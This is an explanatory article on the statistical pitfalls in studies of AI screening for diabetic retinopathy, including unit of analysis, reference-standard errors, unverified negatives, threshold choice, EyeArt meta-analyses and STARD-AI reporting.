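Suppose a system flags 85% of diseased eyes and clears 92% of healthy ones, its errors in a person's two eyes are independent, and a flag in either eye leads to a referral. The system would refer 98% of people with disease in both eyes and 86% of those with disease in one, but it would clear only 85% of people with two healthy eyes. Counting by person therefore gives a higher sensitivity and a lower specificity than counting by eye. In practice the differences are smaller, because a person's two eyes tend to be similar.

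As expected, pooled sensitivity was higher and specificity lower when results were counted by patient rather than by eye. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* found a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 92.0% in ten datasets counted by patient, and 91.2% and 93.9% in seven counted by eye. The two groups came from different studies with different patients, and their confidence intervals overlap, so the unit of analysis may explain only part of the differences.

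The unit also affects how precise a result appears. A study of 200 eyes from 100 people holds less information than a study of 200 eyes from 200 people. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of eyes or photographs per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With two eyes and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1.5, so 200 eyes give about as much precision as 133 independent ones. A confidence interval calculated without this correction is too narrow. The Seoul study had 6,904 photographs from 2,593 patients, so patients with more photographs could also have influenced the result more.

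If some of a person's photographs are used in training and others in the test, the network can score well partly because it was trained on photographs of the same person. Jena and Rayguru avoided this by dividing their 17,563 patients, rather than the 35,126 photographs, among training, threshold-setting and testing.

### Errors in the reference standard

A grader's mistakes can make an accurate system appear less accurate. Suppose a system that never makes a mistake is tested on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have referable disease. The reference standard comes from one grader, who identifies 90 of the 100 cases and wrongly records disease in 45 of the other 900 people. Of the 135 people the grader labelled as diseased, the system flags only the 90 who have referable disease, so its measured sensitivity is 67%, although it found all 100 real cases.

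Reported accuracy can also be too high. Software that learned from graders with the same habits as the reference graders may repeat their mistakes and score close to 100%. Ophthalmology Times' *AI systems demonstrate promising potential for DR screening, study finds* describes a meta-analysis in which the human reference standards differed between studies. The researchers who did the meta-analysis warn that bias could have raised or lowered the accuracy results.

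The Brussels and Lodi studies each relied on a single specialist's grading. Vassallo and colleagues note that graders disagree most about the boundary between mild and moderate retinopathy, which was also the threshold for referral at Lodi. If a second grader had reclassified five of the 75 missed mild cases as moderate, DAIRET's sensitivity for referable disease would have been 83% instead of 100%.

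Having a second specialist grade the same photographs at least shows how often specialists disagree. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, a Danish study, another ophthalmologist regraded every photograph taken at the eye practices, and neither doctor knew the other's grades or the software's results. Researchers must then decide how to handle disagreements. The Indian check on ARDA kept only photographs on which all three graders eventually agreed. In Navarre, an ophthalmologist's review found that many apparent false alarms were correct.

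*Effectiveness of screening modalities for early detection of diabetic retinopathy* judges the literature more favorably on this point than some other reviews do. It rates most of 45 studies as having a low risk of bias, because they typically sampled patients consecutively or from a whole population and had certified ophthalmologists settle the grades. It also credits nearly all of them with using every available image, but a study can meet that standard after its researchers have discarded the unreadable images.

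### Disease among people nobody checked

As with London's first graders, a system's misses go uncounted if nobody checks the people it clears.

Suppose a system screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and catches 80 cases but misses 20. If doctors check only the people it flags, they find 80 cases, all flagged, and the sensitivity appears to be 100%. If they also check a random tenth of the people it cleared, they find about two of the 20 missed cases. Dividing 80 by 82 gives an apparent sensitivity of 98%. Researchers should multiply the two cases by ten, because each represents about ten missed cases, which brings the estimate back to 80%.

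This correction works only if the sample is random, and it is imprecise when the sample contains few missed cases. Finding one missed case instead of two would raise the estimate to 89%, and finding none would raise it to 100%.

A study that plans to check every patient can still have gaps. At Lodi, the ophthalmologist did not fully grade 15 patients whom DAIRET had cleared. Vassallo and colleagues calculated that sensitivity would fall to 62.5% if all 15 had referable disease. That is very unlikely, because only 2.4% of the other patients had it, but the ophthalmologist had recorded retinopathy without a grade in two of the 15, so their risk was higher than average.

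### The mix of patients

The London comparison showed that overall sensitivity depends on how many patients have each grade of disease. MONA's sensitivity was 84.2%, with mild retinopathy and maculopathy making up 76% of the referable cases. If they had made up half, and moderate to severe and proliferative disease the rest, its sensitivity would have been about 89%, enough to meet the 85% standard for English graders.

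A hospital clinic, or a trial that seeks out people at high risk, can have a high proportion of patients with retinopathy. In the smartphone study, 64.5% of the patients analysed had retinopathy, compared with 17.6% at Lodi. The IDx-DR trial's specificity was statistically corrected for recruiting people at high risk, but its sensitivity was not.

### When researchers choose the threshold

Researchers can make a system look more accurate by choosing its operating threshold after they have seen the results. Suppose a study has 20 diseased patients and its researchers set the threshold just below the lowest of their 20 scores. Sensitivity in that study is then guaranteed to be 100%. A new diseased patient from the same population has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring lower than all 20, so the expected sensitivity in future patients is 95%. With only ten diseased patients, it would be 91%. The RetCAD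 thresholds at Karlsburg have this weakness.

Using separate patients for the two steps avoids the problem. Jena and Rayguru set their thresholds on 5,972 photographs, aiming for a sensitivity of 95%, and then tested them on 5,270 others. One of their networks reached 94.9%. Lowering the target to 90% reduced false alarms by about 17%, so the choice of target alone changed the reported specificity.

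### Summary figures and the EyeArt meta-analyses

Jena and Rayguru's three networks had almost identical areas under the curve, between 0.746 and 0.750. At the threshold meant to catch 95% of cases, the network with the highest area raised 3,312 false alarms, while another raised 3,220. A reader who compared only the areas would have picked the wrong network for that task. The difference is modest, though, and these were weak research networks that wrongly flagged more than 80% of healthy photographs.

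Guedes Guedes, Saavedra Santana and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of the EyeArt Artificial Intelligence System for Diabetic Retinopathy*, summarise 17 studies with an area of 0.932 and a pooled diagnostic odds ratio, which they give as a logarithm, 3.96. The ratio compares the odds of a flag in diseased and healthy people:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

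A log odds ratio of 3.96 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 52. A system with 95% sensitivity and 73% specificity has about that ratio, and so does one with 73% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but the first misses one diseased person in 20 and the second misses more than one in four. Moving a system's threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, or the reverse, and can leave the odds ratio much the same. This helps explain why Guedes Guedes and colleagues found no significant variation in the odds ratio between studies, although sensitivity and specificity did vary.

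Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give more useful figures in *Diagnostic Accuracy of EyeArt for Fundus-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. They also pooled 17 studies, with 162,695 examinations, and estimated a sensitivity of 95% (92% to 97%) and a specificity of 81% (74% to 87%) for referable disease. Their statistical model estimates the two measures together and allows EyeArt's true accuracy to differ between studies. The intervals therefore show the uncertainty in the average across studies, and results at a new clinic could fall outside them.

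In the London programme, EyeArt's specificity for referable disease was far below that average, at about 60%, or 58% if visits with images that human graders could not read are counted as having no referable disease. Much of the gap probably arose because the software was set to flag any retinopathy. Its sensitivity was 98%, slightly above the pooled estimate.

Wang and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence as high for sensitivity and moderate for specificity. They found similar accuracy whether or not studies included ungradable images, but that comparison depends on how well the original papers reported those images. Glance's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* reports that many of the studies did not define or count ungradable images consistently, and often did not explain how EyeArt handled them. A pooled sensitivity could therefore combine figures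 from all three columns of the worked example. Glance adds that only 11 of the studies tested EyeArt outside the country where it was developed, and most came from wealthy countries.

Pooled analyses can report results by severity grade only if the original studies did. *Real-World Prospective Validation and Economic Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Ran, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found too few studies of several severity levels, or of macular oedema, to analyse them separately. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union* (Grzybowski and Jin, 2026) found that the evidence on certified systems was especially uneven for sight-threatening disease.

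### The maker's involvement

Besides choosing the photographs, a maker can influence a study by running the software or helping to write the paper. In the smartphone study, the researchers sent 2,408 photographs to Eyenuk for analysis. Eyenuk employees co-wrote *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, which analysed 101,710 of 107,001 consecutive visits to American clinics. If Wang and colleagues included that study, it supplied 63% of their examinations, though it would carry much less than 63% of the weight in their model.

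A maker's involvement in a study does not prove that the result is biased. Wang and colleagues found that specificity varied only slightly with the maker's involvement, and they report no such difference for sensitivity. Independent studies can also be weak. The Brussels researchers declared no competing interests, but their main figures omit 52 patients and rely on one grader. An outside team may also know less about the software than its maker does.

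### What STARD-AI asks researchers to report

Many of these choices are defensible as long as readers can see them. STARD 2015 is a checklist for reporting any study of diagnostic accuracy. Researchers who follow it should report how many people entered the study, where participants dropped out, how the researchers handled missing or unclear results, and whether they fixed the threshold in advance. They should also include a table comparing the test's results with the reference standard.

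*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) added items to the STARD checklist on the software, the data behind it and fairness between patient groups. The plan for the guideline, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, argued that much of the evidence on diagnostic software had been published without such guidance, which made studies hard to judge or compare.

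Vassallo and colleagues followed STARD-AI in their Lodi study. Their paper includes a diagram showing how 1,085 examinations were reduced to the 1,051 in the analysis, and a table of DAIRET's results for each grade of disease. They name the software version and explain that users cannot change the threshold. They also report that the maker does not document how DAIRET combines a patient's four photographs into one result, and has not released details of the network's design or the make-up of its training data.

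The study had only one grader and no more than 25 referable cases. Good reporting did not correct these weaknesses, but it let readers work out how much they could matter. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists some limits of the guideline itself. The checklist is long, lacks detailed instructions and may become outdated as the technology changes. It also depends on journals, researchers and regulators choosing to use it.

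### What to look for in an accuracy claim

- The exact disease grade that counts as positive, since "referable" has no fixed meaning.
- The number of people who came for screening, the number who got a result, and how the researchers counted the rest. If a clinic would not follow up people without a result, multiplying the sensitivity by the share who got one gives a rough idea of how much disease it would catch.
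- Whether the figures count photographs, eyes or people.
- Who set the reference standard, what images they used, and whether they checked people whom the software had cleared.
- How many people had the disease and how severe it was. A study of 10,000 people with 20 cases is a small study of sensitivity.
- Sensitivity and specificity at the same threshold, with confidence intervals, and whether the researchers chose that threshold before seeing the results.
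- Which version of the software the researchers tested, who ran it and who paid.
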